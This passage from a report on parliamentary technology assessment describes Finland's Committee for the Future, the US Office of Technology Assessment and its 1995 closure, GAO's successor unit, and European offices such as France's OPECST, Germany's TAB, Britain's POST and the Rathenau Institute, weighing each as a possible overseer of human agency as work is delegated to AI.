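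Linturi and Kuusi then scored each technology in each area, which meant 2,000 scores. The possible scores were 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20:

| Score | What the technology could do in that area once mature |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing for which there is tangible evidence |
| 1 | Bring enough benefit to be worth using |
| 3 | Make a difference of €2–20, or 1–10 hours, per person a year |
| 5 | Make a difference of €20–200, or 10–100 hours, per person a year |
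| 10 | Make the challenger possible, with an effect above €200 per person a year or on the weekly life of one person in ten |
| 20 | Have an effect of that size and be something the challenger cannot do without |

Linturi and Kuusi added up each technology's 20 scores and multiplied the sum by a maturity rating, from 1 for a principle proven only in theory to 7 for competing products with growing sales. Experts reviewed the results in 12 workshops, but Linturi and Kuusi settled the final numbers themselves because they thought nobody else knew enough about all 20 areas to make a 5 in health care mean the same as a 5 in logistics.

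Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, came first. Their scores added up to 191, which was multiplied by a maturity rating of 5 to give 955 points, compared with 670 for self-driving vehicles. Technologies with many uses score higher under this method. A cure for dementia got the maximum score for health care but only 132 points overall, because it would change little elsewhere.

One of the 20 areas was "power structures", meaning how people make decisions together in public life, and neural networks scored 20 there too. So in 2018 the committee had a table in which AI ranked first and was rated essential to a possible change in how societies make decisions. But the scores measure only the size of an effect, not whether it is helpful or harmful, so they don't show whether people would gain or lose control. They also leave out indirect effects, which are central to Kulveit and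 colleagues' argument that losses of influence spread from one system to another.

The rankings have held up fairly well. A 2016 follow-up found some clear misses, but the 25 technologies with the highest scores in 2013 had matured fastest on average, followed by the next 25. Linturi led these reports, so he was checking his own forecasts. Readers included ministries, teachers and the city of Helsinki, which used the 2018 edition in long-term planning. The member of parliament Ville Vähämäki writes in his preface to that edition, Linturi and Kuusi's *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (2018), that the committee also wanted 100 proposals for laws that would make the technologies easier to adopt. Linturi and colleagues report that many expert statements to parliamentary committees have mentioned the results, but they name no law that changed because of them.

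In 2022 they also rejected letting AI do the assessment, because they expected it to be weak at understanding social needs. Two years later the committee began testing generative AI on a study of humanoid robots. The newest edition used it in most steps of the method, according to EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer*. Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) set explicit limits on how the AI could work in *Societal transformations 2026*, and one of their aims was to see how much of the process it could support. They designed the report's appendices, which are over 2,000 pages long, mainly for AI systems to read. The committee, which might oversee how people delegate to AI, has therefore delegated much of its own technology assessment to AI, and members who want to check the evidence will probably need an AI system to find it.

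### Does anyone listen?

Koskimaa and Raunio tried to answer this by analysing parliamentary documents and interviewing 14 people in spring 2019, for about 17 hours in total. Six were current or former members or chairs of the committee, seven were senior figures in parliament and one worked in the Prime Minister's Office. The interviewees knew the committee well but were not a sample of ordinary members of parliament.

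The interviews suggest that parliament accepts the committee but rarely reads its work. Parliament could abolish it by changing its own standing orders, but Koskimaa and Raunio found no interest in doing so. The committee doesn't threaten any party or other committee, it is well regarded abroad, and a politician can hardly say in public that the future doesn't matter. Its reports usually get little attention because few members have time for long, detailed documents that are hard to connect with other parliamentary business. Earlier research, including Arter's *The model for parliaments in the future?* (2000), found that the committee's own members knew it had low status and little effect on legislation, but were satisfied with it as a place to learn.

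The committee's influence is mostly indirect. Members take what they learn to their other committees and party groups, and ministry officials read the reports more than members of parliament do. Interviewees named reports on welfare reform, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes. EPTA's Finnish entry gives a stronger example, in which the government used almost all of a report on the information society as a government programme, including its title, "A Caring, Encouraging and Creative Finland". Interviewees also said that very good reports sometimes had no effect.

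The committee's supporters like to cite its former members, who offer encouraging but weak evidence of its influence. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the time of the study had served on it, but ambitious politicians may simply join the committee on their way to higher office. One of the four, Jyrki Katainen, said that his two terms there had significantly affected his political priorities, though he was speaking at the committee's 25th anniversary ball, where praise would be expected. Juha Sipilä, who sat on the committee from 2011 to 2014, started policies as prime minister on themes he had worked on there.

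In *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025) compared what the same people said in parliament before, during and after their time on the committee. Members used about one more future-focused sentence in every 300 than non-members did. The effect is statistically significant, and comparing the same people over time makes it harder to attribute to the kind of person who joins. But it is very small, and it is easier for members to talk about the future than to vote for policies that serve it.

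### A harmless sideshow?

A critic could conclude from this that the committee is a discussion club. Koskimaa and Raunio accept that it could be seen as a "harmless sideshow", since a government can legitimately ignore its advice and please its own supporters instead. The committee made 39 foreign trips in seven years of the 2010s, and some of its more extravagant experiments with public participation attracted ridicule.

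The committee's record of anticipating events is also open to question. Merja Mäkisalo-Ropponen, then its vice-chair, told a seminar in Helsinki that immigration should not have come as a surprise, and would not have if people had studied the Middle East more carefully. Her speech, in the Parliament of Finland's *For the Next Generations* (2016), presents this as a reason to have such committees, but Finland had already had one for 23 years by then.

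Defenders reply that the committee can work by consensus only because it keeps its distance from daily politics. Mäkisalo-Ropponen called it the only forum in parliament where government and opposition parties can assess the whole political system together. If it routinely examined bills for their long-term effects, as some scholars propose, it would become more like the other committees and might well divide as they do. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a June 2026 report by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues from the democracy organisation International IDEA, also argues that such bodies do best when they stay apart from day-to-day legislation, and that those which intervened in decisions often drew criticism.

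The defence explains well why the committee has survived, but it is less persuasive as a case for making the committee an overseer. Government and opposition would probably disagree about whether a ministry should go on paying human caseworkers, because the question involves money and jobs. A committee that values agreement would be tempted to avoid the question or answer it vaguely. Its members also belong to the parties they would have to criticise, and a government with a majority in parliament will usually have a majority on the committee.

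### Nineteen bodies, fifteen survivors

Other parliaments have copied the idea, especially since 2010, and their committees now hold world summits. Averchenkova and colleagues count 19 parliamentary bodies for the future, of which 15 are still active. Of the 19, twelve are or were committees, and the others are two research institutes, three cross-party groups and two commissioners or ombudspersons. The count of active bodies is generous because it includes Hungary's ombudsman, a post that has lost much of its power.

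Koskimaa and Raunio's 2023 study examined ten of these bodies, using documents and interviews with ten officials and members of parliament. It found them much like the Finnish original, with freedom to choose their subjects, little party discipline and limited political impact. Some parliaments resisted even such limited committees, and Germany's twice rejected a full committee for the future because existing committees feared a "supercommittee" that could override them. The Philippine Senate's committee has gone further than most by promoting bills, including one on sustainable budgeting.

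Four bodies have closed: three committees and Israel's commissioner, who could delay legislation and made enemies in parliament. Argentina's Senate created its committee in mid-2019 and asked it to study the future of work over the next 10 to 20 years. The committee held some of its planned meetings, but the government changed in December, the Senate discontinued the committee, and the study never appeared.

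Brazil's Senate committee lasted much longer, from 2013 to 2023. Its 11 senators held public hearings and published reports on subjects such as sustainable cities and education. Averchenkova and colleagues attribute the end of the Argentine and Brazilian committees to changes in parliamentary majorities or in the position of their main political sponsors. They also list a committee in Paraguay's Chamber of Deputies that lasted only from 2022 to 2023, but give no reason for its closure.

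Koskimaa and Raunio argue that the more influence such a committee has, the less likely it is to last, because a powerful body threatens established politicians and a weak one does not. Israel fits that pattern. The Argentine and Brazilian committees had little power, but that was not enough to keep them going. Both also lacked the Finnish committee's regular exchange with the government. The Argentine committee had no firm place in dealings between government and parliament, and the Brazilian one met the government mainly at hearings. Finland's committee responds to a government report in every parliamentary term, and only parliament can release the government from writing it. That duty to report has probably protected the committee at least as much as its harmlessness has.

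## What did the US Office of Technology Assessment do, and why was it closed?

Members of Finland's committee study the future themselves with a staff of four, whereas the US Congress hired experts to do this work. Its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had up to 143 employees, many outside contractors and a budget that reached $21.3 million a year. Between 1972 and 1995 it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Congress then stopped funding it, although the congressman who led the cut admitted on the House floor that the office had "done a good job".

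### Advice from outside the executive branch

Technology assessment began as an idea for limiting environmental damage. But Congress founded OTA mainly to get technical advice from outside the executive branch, according to Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995). Federal agencies made many of the proposals for new technology and sent their own specialists to testify about them. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in 1972 that members of Congress were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by this expertise.

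The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 made it OTA's basic function to give Congress early indications of the probable good and bad effects of technology, whether physical, biological, economic, social or political. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA had to identify likely effects, trace causes where it could, compare other ways of reaching the same goal, and point out where the evidence was insufficient. A remit this broad would cover delegation to AI in private firms as well as in government.

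The Act also required federal agencies to give OTA information on request, and it let the office's governing board subpoena witnesses and documents. The Welsh commissioner, by contrast, can get information only from listed public bodies. But OTA never used its subpoena power. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of the office, explained why in the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. Many board members also chaired committees, and they probably thought a subpoena from OTA would be an overreach. If an agency was reluctant to hand something over, a board member could step in, and a committee could issue its own subpoena if necessary.

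The board had twelve voting members, six from each chamber, split evenly between the majority and minority parties. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss a director sooner. OTA also had an advisory council of ten outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies. Emilio Daddario, who as a congressman had introduced the first bill to create OTA, said in 1977 that Congress had invented this council in a hurry and never properly defined its role.

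Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start an assessment. The director's freedom was also limited in practice. The second director, Russell Peterson, wanted OTA to look further ahead and drew up a list of priorities for it. According to Blair, the committee chairs on the board decided this would take resources away from the studies they wanted. The next director, John Gibbons, tried to balance long-term work with the chairs' requests. A study of a slow trend such as the loss of human influence would therefore have had to compete for staff with work on whatever bills the chairs were handling that year.

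### One assessment, from request to release

In the mid-1980s, the House Committee on Government Operations and a House Judiciary subcommittee on civil and constitutional rights asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to look at new communication and computer technologies. One of the two resulting reports, *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), covered employers' use of computers to monitor office workers. It is an example of how OTA worked, and it deals with a slow change in people's control over their own work, one of the changes an overseer of human agency would have to follow.

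OTA first assembled an advisory panel of 17 people who could be expected to disagree. An engineer from Carnegie Mellon University chaired it, and the members included managers from IBM and other companies, a union official, a civil liberties lawyer, a sociologist and a National Security Agency scientist. The panel gave advice and criticism, but OTA alone took responsibility for the report. Members did not have to endorse it, so they could keep disagreeing without delaying it.

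A small project team collected the evidence with the help of contractors. One contractor drew on visits and interviews at 110 public and private offices. Another had surveyed 365 employees and 27 supervisors at six companies. OTA's own staff interviewed people at 35 workplaces, and a group of trade unions supplied 34 case examples. The project also had help from about 50 outside reviewers and contributors from unions, universities, government agencies and companies such as AT&T and American Express.

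An assessment usually took between 18 months and two years, and most of OTA's publications were between 100 and 300 pages long. Costs are harder to establish, but Congress set aside $1 million for a single study of energy policy in fiscal 1978. The following year, senators heard complaints that many of OTA's contracts had run over time or budget. OTA replied that it brought in contractors early to help define a study and often had to change their assignments as the study took shape. According to The Scientist, Congress and the public received finished reports at the same time.

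OTA's reports ended with policy options and did not recommend one. The office had made recommendations in its first assessment, but Blair thinks it soon saw this as a mistake. Choosing a policy means weighing values and interests that a technical study cannot settle, and elected politicians regard that as their job. OTA also served both parties, and would have lost the support of one each time it took a side. Jon Peha, an engineer who has written on advice to Congress, argued that many members want a trustworthy account of the advantages and drawbacks of each choice, and do not want to be told what to do.

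In a later study for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Richard Sclove objected that this gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because value judgments also go into choosing and framing a question. He found OTA inconsistent on ethical and social effects, poor at bringing in the informed views of ordinary people, and prone to missing effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact. That last weakness would matter a great deal here, since Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence to spread from one part of society to another. Former OTA staff rejected part of the criticism and pointed to the many organised groups that took part in their studies.

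### What the office learned about monitored workers

OTA estimated that employers judged 4 to 6 million American office workers partly or wholly on computer-generated statistics. Most of these workers did clerical or other repetitive jobs. The software could count keystrokes, time each transaction and record every break. Supervisors could also listen to telephone calls without the worker or the customer knowing.

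Many workers called computer monitoring an invasion of privacy, but OTA thought privacy was only part of the problem. Supervisors had always been able to watch most of the monitored activities, so tracking them by computer usually broke no privacy law. The central issues were "fairness, dignity, autonomy, and control". For example, two clerks may finish the same amount of work in a day even though one is fast in the morning and the other takes many short breaks. An employer who sees only the daily total has no reason to interfere, but one with a record of every minute can regulate the pace, and the clerks then lose some control over how they do their jobs.

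*The Electronic Supervisor* placed this in a long history. In early American industry, families working at home set their own pace. Factories then brought workers together under an overseer. In the 1910s, employers began to adopt Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", which moved decisions about how to do each task from workers to managers. Office computers continued the process. No single step took away workers' control over their work, and each had a business reason. The invented benefits office at the start of this report loses its caseworkers' judgment in much the same way.

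American law did not require employers to monitor staff fairly or consult them about monitoring, and unions represented fewer than one in five office workers. In Norway, Sweden and West Germany, where workers had more say, employers generally used the technology to measure groups instead of individuals. OTA found reason to believe that monitoring caused stress, but existing research could not separate the effects of monitoring from those of badly designed jobs, poor lighting or machines that set the pace of work.

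The report gave Congress three options. Congress could leave the matter to employers, workers and the states. It could fund research on stress and regulate if monitoring proved to be a health hazard. Or it could legislate, either by giving employees general rights at work or by restricting particular practices. OTA listed reasons to wait and reasons to act immediately, and warned that rules aimed only at specific kinds of monitoring would produce patchwork solutions.

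Newspapers reported the findings, and Representative Don Edwards told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Growing concern about privacy on the job*, that there was "an epidemic of monitoring". Any effect on the law is much harder to find. A retrospective by the UC Berkeley Labor Center is titled *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights*. It reviews later research which found that monitoring does increase stress, as OTA had suspected. It also describes OTA as having recommended a "wait and see" approach, though the office had set this out as only one of several options, so a convenient option can be read as expert advice even when the office doesn't recommend it.

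The study is good evidence that a technology assessment body can examine a gradual loss of control before a disaster forces it to. OTA also expected monitoring to spread from clerks to workers at every level as email and similar tools became common. But it measured the problem only once, and an overseer would need to repeat the survey every few years. The Act also did not require anyone to respond to OTA's findings.

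### A fight over missile defence

OTA's reputation for neutrality took years to build. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, appropriators had cut the agency's budget, and a New York Times columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), credits the recovery to the board becoming less involved in OTA's work. Board members, who had placed their own aides inside OTA, took a smaller role in hiring staff and choosing advisory panels. Gibbons, who became director in 1979, deliberately stayed out of party disputes.

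President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan announced in 1983 to shield the country from ballistic missiles, tested this. In 1984 OTA published a background paper in which Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, doubted that the shield would work. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA declined. It published two more critical reports on the subject, in 1985 and 1988.

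The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balance. It complained that the three analysts Gibbons chose to review Carter's paper were unsympathetic to missile defence. But in the same paper, Heritage judged OTA's quality control to be as careful as that of its sister agencies and said Congress needed such analysis. Senator Jesse Helms was harsher, calling the missile-defence work "pernicious and distorted" in 1988. Blair, who was at OTA at the time, says that Carter had asked a narrow technical question and that the evidence clearly pointed to no.

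### The cut of 1995

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink government, including Congress's own staff. OTA accounted for about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. The Harvard Ash Center (2024) describes its removal as part of "a largely symbolic cost-savings effort", and Blair agrees that symbolism mattered. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, lost far more jobs in those years, but closing OTA was the only way the new majority could claim to have eliminated an entire agency.

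Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, argued that OTA was redundant because GAO, the Congressional Research Service, the National Academy of Sciences or private contractors could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the other agencies were busy and facing cuts of their own. Some Republicans also defended OTA. Senator Charles Grassley, a member of its board since 1987, feared that without it Congress would depend on organisations with a stake in the programmes they described.

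Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have moved most of OTA's analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde, a fellow Republican, told the House that this would save about a third of the budget without losing the function. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the House adopted a transfer, but the committee objected that a merger would harm the research service. The final law, signed in November 1995, contained no transfer and gave OTA $3.6 million for an orderly shutdown.

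Later events weakened the argument about duplication. GAO had to build the capacity that Packard thought it already had, and this took more than twenty years.

The complaint about slowness had more substance. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, recalled that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Other sources of expert advice have the same problem, and OTA's staff could work quickly once they knew a subject. For instance, after they finished an assessment on air pollution, committees debating the Clean Air Act asked them to work out how specific clauses would affect individual states. But members who never dealt with the staff would have noticed only the late reports.

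People who knew the office disagree about how much the charge of bias contributed to its closure. Granger Morgan, the engineer who had chaired the panel on computer monitoring, wrote just after the closure that OTA was small and "got lost in the dust" of a rush to cut. Thirty years later he told Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, that its work on missile defence had been part of the problem. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, had called OTA a bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats that often gave bad advice. Blair doubts that the missile reports were the most important cause. They had appeared between seven and eleven years earlier, and OTA had kept its funding throughout. The reports probably made OTA an easier choice for Republicans who were already looking for something to cut.

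### The price of neutrality

Political scientist Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* uses OTA to study how an institution's structure shapes the behaviour of its experts, and it is the usual starting point for a less partisan explanation of the closure. An office answerable to both parties and both chambers has good reason to avoid taking sides, because any of them can punish it. Neutrality served OTA well in the 1980s, but Bimber also observed that its role in policymaking was less formal and less firmly established than that of its sibling agencies. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) concludes that neutrality left OTA with few enemies but no constituency to support it when the cuts came.

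About a third of the members were new after the 1994 elections, and Blair says these newcomers did not know what OTA was or think it important. OTA's supporters had been the leaders of the standing committees, many of whom had just lost their positions. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the closure to a lack of demand, since too few members had ever used the office.

Neutrality only partly explains the closure, however, and the rule on who could ask OTA for help probably did more damage. The Congressional Research Service is also neutral, and it survived. It answers questions from every member, while OTA worked for committee chairs. OTA could have done small jobs for newly elected members without giving up its balanced board or its refusal to recommend policies. The crisis of 1977 also suggests that a more partisan OTA would have been no safer, because its budget fell when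 people thought it belonged to Senator Kennedy.

OTA also had no fixed place in the legislative calendar. In Finland, by contrast, the government must send parliament a report on the future every term, and parliament's Committee for the Future must respond to it. Congress could pass any bill without hearing from OTA, so closing the office left no gap in congressional procedure.

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so American law still provides for the office's board, its subpoena power and its director's six-year term. But the Act did little to protect the office, which needed a new appropriation every year and has had no funding since early 1996.

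### GAO's assessment unit

GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, gradually took on this work. In 2001, Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot, which became a study of fingerprint scans and other biometric checks at the border. In 2019, at Congress's request, GAO set up a larger unit, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, which it planned to expand from 49 people to as many as 140. By April 2020, GAO had published 16 technology assessments.

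GAO's output has risen since then. It told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published nearly 40 assessments since 2019. It also issues two-page explainers, some on AI, and in November 2024 it began a series on emerging trends that could affect Americans within ten years. This series is closer to regular monitoring than anything Peterson's board approved.

The unit has some of OTA's weaknesses and a few of its own. It has no board drawn equally from both parties, and as of 2020 Congress had instructed it only through reports accompanying spending bills, not by statute. Blair thinks GAO has not reproduced the peer review and access to outside experts that made OTA's assessments strong. The unit's study of semiconductors came late in the drafting of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and contained little about how to turn its ideas into policy.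 The unit's director told the Washington Monthly that its influence on the law was probably limited.

GAO's budget is also under threat. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, for a bill that would have cut it by nearly half (Roll Call, 2025). The cut would have totaled $396.5 million and put about 2,200 jobs at risk, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that he would have to reduce investment in science and technology and stop all technical assistance to Congress.

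The cut did not become law. In May 2026 the same committee proposed $611.9 million for fiscal 2027, which Roll Call described as 25% less than the year before. This implies that GAO had about $816 million in fiscal 2026, close to its earlier level. The committee approved the new cut 34 to 28. The House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) records two Democratic attempts to give GAO more money, which failed 27 to 33 and 27 to 34. The bill would also stop GAO from suing over money that a president refuses to spend, unless Congress authorises the case.

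GAO's technology analysts have little to do with that dispute over presidential spending, but they share a budget with the lawyers and auditors who are involved in it. A unit inside a larger agency avoids OTA's problem of being small enough to abolish outright, but it can lose its staff because of a dispute about something else.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

OTA came closest to revival in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill with $6 million to restart it, but the final law left the money out. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that year to modernise the office, and 51 members co-sponsored it. Later versions had 31 and then 11 co-sponsors.

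In a letter, Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) again asked the appropriators for $6 million to restart OTA, this time for fiscal 2026. Thirty-four House Democrats endorsed the letter, but OTA was not restarted. None of the committee's recorded votes on Congress's budget in May 2026 concerned OTA.

The campaign gained a Republican sponsor on 29 October 2026, when Jay Obernolte of California joined Takano and three other Democrats in introducing H.R. 10946. The bill would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and require it to answer questions within two weeks. Scientists and engineers could join for up to a year, on leave from universities or industry, and the office would have to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. These provisions address the complaints made about OTA in 1995. But the bill specifies no funding, and Congress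 had only about two months left to pass it, as Will (2026) noted in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*.

A coalition of policy groups and academics wants Congress to provide the money without waiting for the bill. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), dated 19 November, asks congressional leaders for $20 million, perhaps as soon as December, when a temporary funding law expires. OTA received $48 million in its last full year, in today's money. The signatories disagree about how to regulate AI, but they all think Congress should have its own experts to check what companies and agencies tell it. They expect the office to answer technical questions in weeks and anticipate new developments.

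A two-week deadline would make the office useful to more members and might protect it better than OTA's long reports did. But questions about current bills could fill the staff's time, as the committee chairs' requests did in Peterson's day, and nobody could write a study like *The Electronic Supervisor* in two weeks. The three main AI proposals before Congress in late 2026 focus on evaluating advanced models and blocking dangerous ones, and none appears to give any body the job of tracking how much control people keep as they delegate to AI.

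## How do Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices work, and do they influence decisions?

European parliaments began copying OTA more than a decade before Congress closed it. France set up an office in 1983, Denmark and the Netherlands followed in 1986, and by 1990 the European Parliament, Britain and Germany each had one. French members of parliament had found that they could not judge the government's nuclear, space and cable programmes without relying on the government's own experts. Much the same complaint had led Congress to create OTA.

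Hennen and Nierling (2015), in *TA as an Institutionalized Practice*, trace two aims through the history of technology assessment, public deliberation and expert analysis for lawmakers. OTA concentrated on analysis, but many European offices also had to stimulate public debate, so they developed ways to involve interest groups and ordinary citizens. Three forms of office became common: a committee of members of parliament, a research unit that serves parliament, and an independent institute with parliament as its main client.

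### A committee whose members write the reports

France's office, OPECST, has 18 deputies and 18 senators. The governing bureau of either chamber, or one of its committees, refers a subject to the office, and one or more members act as rapporteurs. The rapporteurs start with a short feasibility study. If their colleagues agree to continue, they hold hearings, visit laboratories and factories, and write the report. A council of scientists advises the office, and the two chambers fund its work. A full report often takes a year or more, though since 2018 OPECST has also published notes of a few pages.

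The rapporteurs can inspect state bodies on site and read their documents, except on military matters and state security. If someone obstructs them, they can ask for the powers of a parliamentary committee of inquiry for up to six months. In principle, these powers leave OPECST well placed to find out what a ministry has handed over to software. But its members are busy politicians who take on only a few large subjects at a time.

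### A research institute under contract

Germany's Bundestag pays a research institute in Karlsruhe from its own budget to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). The institute has done so since 1990, under contracts that parliament renews every few years. Any committee or party group can propose a subject. A small group with a member from each party looks for agreement on what to study, and the committee responsible for research then decides.

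TAB's scientists plan the study, commission papers from outside specialists and combine the results in a report, which often takes about two years. Members decide which questions TAB studies, and the committee must accept the report before publication, but the scientists remain responsible for what it says. This arrangement is slow, and a party group that dislikes a subject can probably keep it off the list of studies.

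Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is also a research unit, but its staff work inside parliament. Both Houses fund it, and a board of their members and outside experts oversees its choice of subjects. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages that takes a few months to produce. Doctoral students on placements write many of them under the supervision of POST's advisers. A POSTnote is short enough for a member to read on the way to a debate, unlike a 300-page OTA assessment.

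### An institute with a public audience

The Dutch government founded what is now the Rathenau Institute in 1986. It works for journalists, professionals and the general public as well as for parliament, and in 2022 it had about 60 employees. According to the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut's *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023), an official review by five outsiders, an eight-member board adopts a work programme every two years. The institute tries to spend about 80% of its plannable time on that programme and keeps the rest for requests and current events. The reviewers noted that even people involved with the institute did not always understand how it chose its priorities.

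According to the Rathenau Instituut's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the board and the education ministry have since agreed that research programmes will run for six years, with a check every two years on whether to adjust them. Six years is long enough to follow a slow trend. The ministry provided €6.0 million of the institute's €7.1 million income in 2025. Most of the rest came from projects for the EU, ministries and research funders. The institute accepts such projects only if they fit its legal tasks and it can publish the results.

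A government ministry therefore pays most of the costs of an office that helps parliament question the government. Despite this apparent weakness, neither the institute's partners nor its wider readership doubted its independence in a survey and focus groups it commissioned in 2022.

Studies vary widely in length. A series of public dialogues on the digital future is running for several years, but a study of whether recommendation algorithms might help outsiders influence elections took much less time. The House of Representatives commissioned it in September 2025, and Rathenau Instituut sent its first findings soon after the October election. It reported that, without internal data from platforms such as Facebook and TikTok, researchers, journalists and politicians could hardly tell whether anyone had coordinated interference. It suggested that members ask the platforms to publish their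 own post-election evaluations. An overseer of delegation to AI would face the same obstacle, because even an office that works quickly would have to ask companies for the evidence.

### From expert study to consensus conference

The offices usually rely on expert study, in which researchers review the literature and the law, interview specialists, and set out what government could do. The Rathenau Institute's 144-page report on online tracking, also done at parliament's request, compared present policy with alternatives such as advertising based on a page's content instead of the reader's past behaviour. Another of its 2025 studies, which came close to the subject of human agency, found that dependence on large technology companies can reduce the say that teachers, civil servants and journalists have over how they do their work, and that society risks losing control of core processes in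 public services.

Some offices also scan for new subjects. *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Frey and colleagues, 2026) is the May 2026 edition of a regular monitoring report on future themes for the Austrian parliament. Such monitoring can bring a trend to members' attention before anyone has proposed a bill about it, though spotting a subject is much easier than measuring it the same way year after year.

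Scenarios are useful for questions with no single likely answer. Analysts describe several possible futures and look for choices that make sense in more than one. For the Dutch intelligence service, the Rathenau Institute compared scenarios of how digital technology might change human interaction over ten years. Its report advised lawmakers to limit intelligence services' use of new data sources and to clarify who supervises them.

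The consensus conference is Denmark's best-known contribution. The Danish Board of Technology adapted it from a method American doctors used to settle disputes about treatment, replacing the panel of doctors with a panel of citizens.

The board first chose a subject that politicians would soon have to deal with and set up a planning group of people with different views on it. It then looked for volunteers, at first through newspaper advertisements and later by writing to people drawn at random. It selected about 15 of those who replied, choosing people who had no professional stake in the subject and who varied in age, sex, education, occupation and home region.

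The panel met for two weekends to read background material, agree on its questions and help choose the experts. The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the press and public. Experts answered the panel's questions on the first day, and the panel cross-examined them on the second. The citizens then withdrew to write a report they could all accept. On the last day they read it aloud, and the experts could correct factual mistakes but could not change the opinions in it. The board then sent the report to members of parliament.

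The first of these conferences, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. The citizens did not want the first national biotechnology research programme to fund work on genetically modified animals, and Parliament later decided that it would not. Supporters of the method often cite this case. But Denmark had already passed a strict law on gene technology in 1986, so members may have favoured such restrictions even without the panel.

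Fifteen people are too few to represent a country, and the organisers decide the subject and much of the background reading. But the panel had time to learn and could challenge the experts face to face, whereas a survey would have recorded what people thought before they knew much about the subject. The Rathenau Institute now uses larger groups. In November 2025 it brought together 50 residents of Friesland and Flevoland for a day to discuss how digital technology could help democracy. It passes the results of such meetings to ministries and parliament.

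### What counts as influence

One of the clearest examples of influence is a French law on nuclear waste. In the late 1980s, residents fought test drilling for an underground waste store, and the government suspended the search for a site. OPECST took up the subject, and the deputy Christian Bataille published its report in December 1990. A law passed a year later followed his approach and ordered up to 15 years of research into several ways of dealing with the waste before parliament would decide. Bataille also steered the bill through the National Assembly. An employee of TAB or POST could not have done that, which shows the advantage of having members of parliament write the reports.

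Most evidence of influence is less direct. The Rathenau Institute counts, for example, website visits, radio and television appearances, and mentions in official parliamentary papers. It published more than 100 reports between 2017 and 2022, which impressed the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut. But the committee pointed out that publishing many reports does not guarantee a contribution to debate or policy, and advised the institute to also judge its effects qualitatively.

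The committee was positive about the institute's influence on public debate, politics and policy. Its best example was a 2017 report on protecting public values in a digital society, which became an important basis for the government's 2018 digital strategy. But the committee relied heavily on the institute's self-evaluation. It held few outside interviews of its own because the consultancy Berenschot, which also supplied the committee's support staff, had already surveyed stakeholders for the institute. The review is therefore better evidence of the institute's reputation than of how many decisions it has changed.

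The institute's own recent examples leave similar questions open. Its board says that work on radioactive waste helped cause a rethink of policy, and that members of parliament often used its material in debates on embryo research. But members may quote a study because it changed their minds or because it supports what they already thought. After the online tracking report came out in June 2025, the responsible state secretary wrote to parliament in December that he took the institute's concerns seriously. His reply is useful because it puts the government's position on record, but it falls well short of a change in the law.

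Influence is hard to show. A minister who adopts an idea has usually heard it from civil servants, lobbyists and journalists too. A report may take years to have an effect, and by then nobody remembers where the argument came from. If it persuades a government to drop a bad plan early, there may be no public trace. Practitioners therefore also count changes in what people know and how they see an issue. These are easier to achieve than changes in decisions, but an overseer that achieved nothing else would not change how the imaginary benefits office works.

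### PACITA and its results

The EU funded a project to spread technology assessment to places without an established office. Parliaments and Civil Society in Technology Assessment (PACITA) ran from 2011 to 2015, involved 15 organisations and concentrated on Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Portugal and the Belgian region of Wallonia.

*Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment Across Europe* (Klüver, Nielsen and Jørgensen, 2016) describes three trial projects. In one, members of several parliaments jointly studied the use of genomics in public health. In another, interest groups in different countries worked through scenarios about care for ageing populations. In the third, citizens in several countries discussed sustainable consumption at the same time, and the organisers concluded that such discussions can separate what citizens want from what decision-makers fear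 they will object to. That finding would be valuable to politicians who avoid long-term measures because voters might dislike them.

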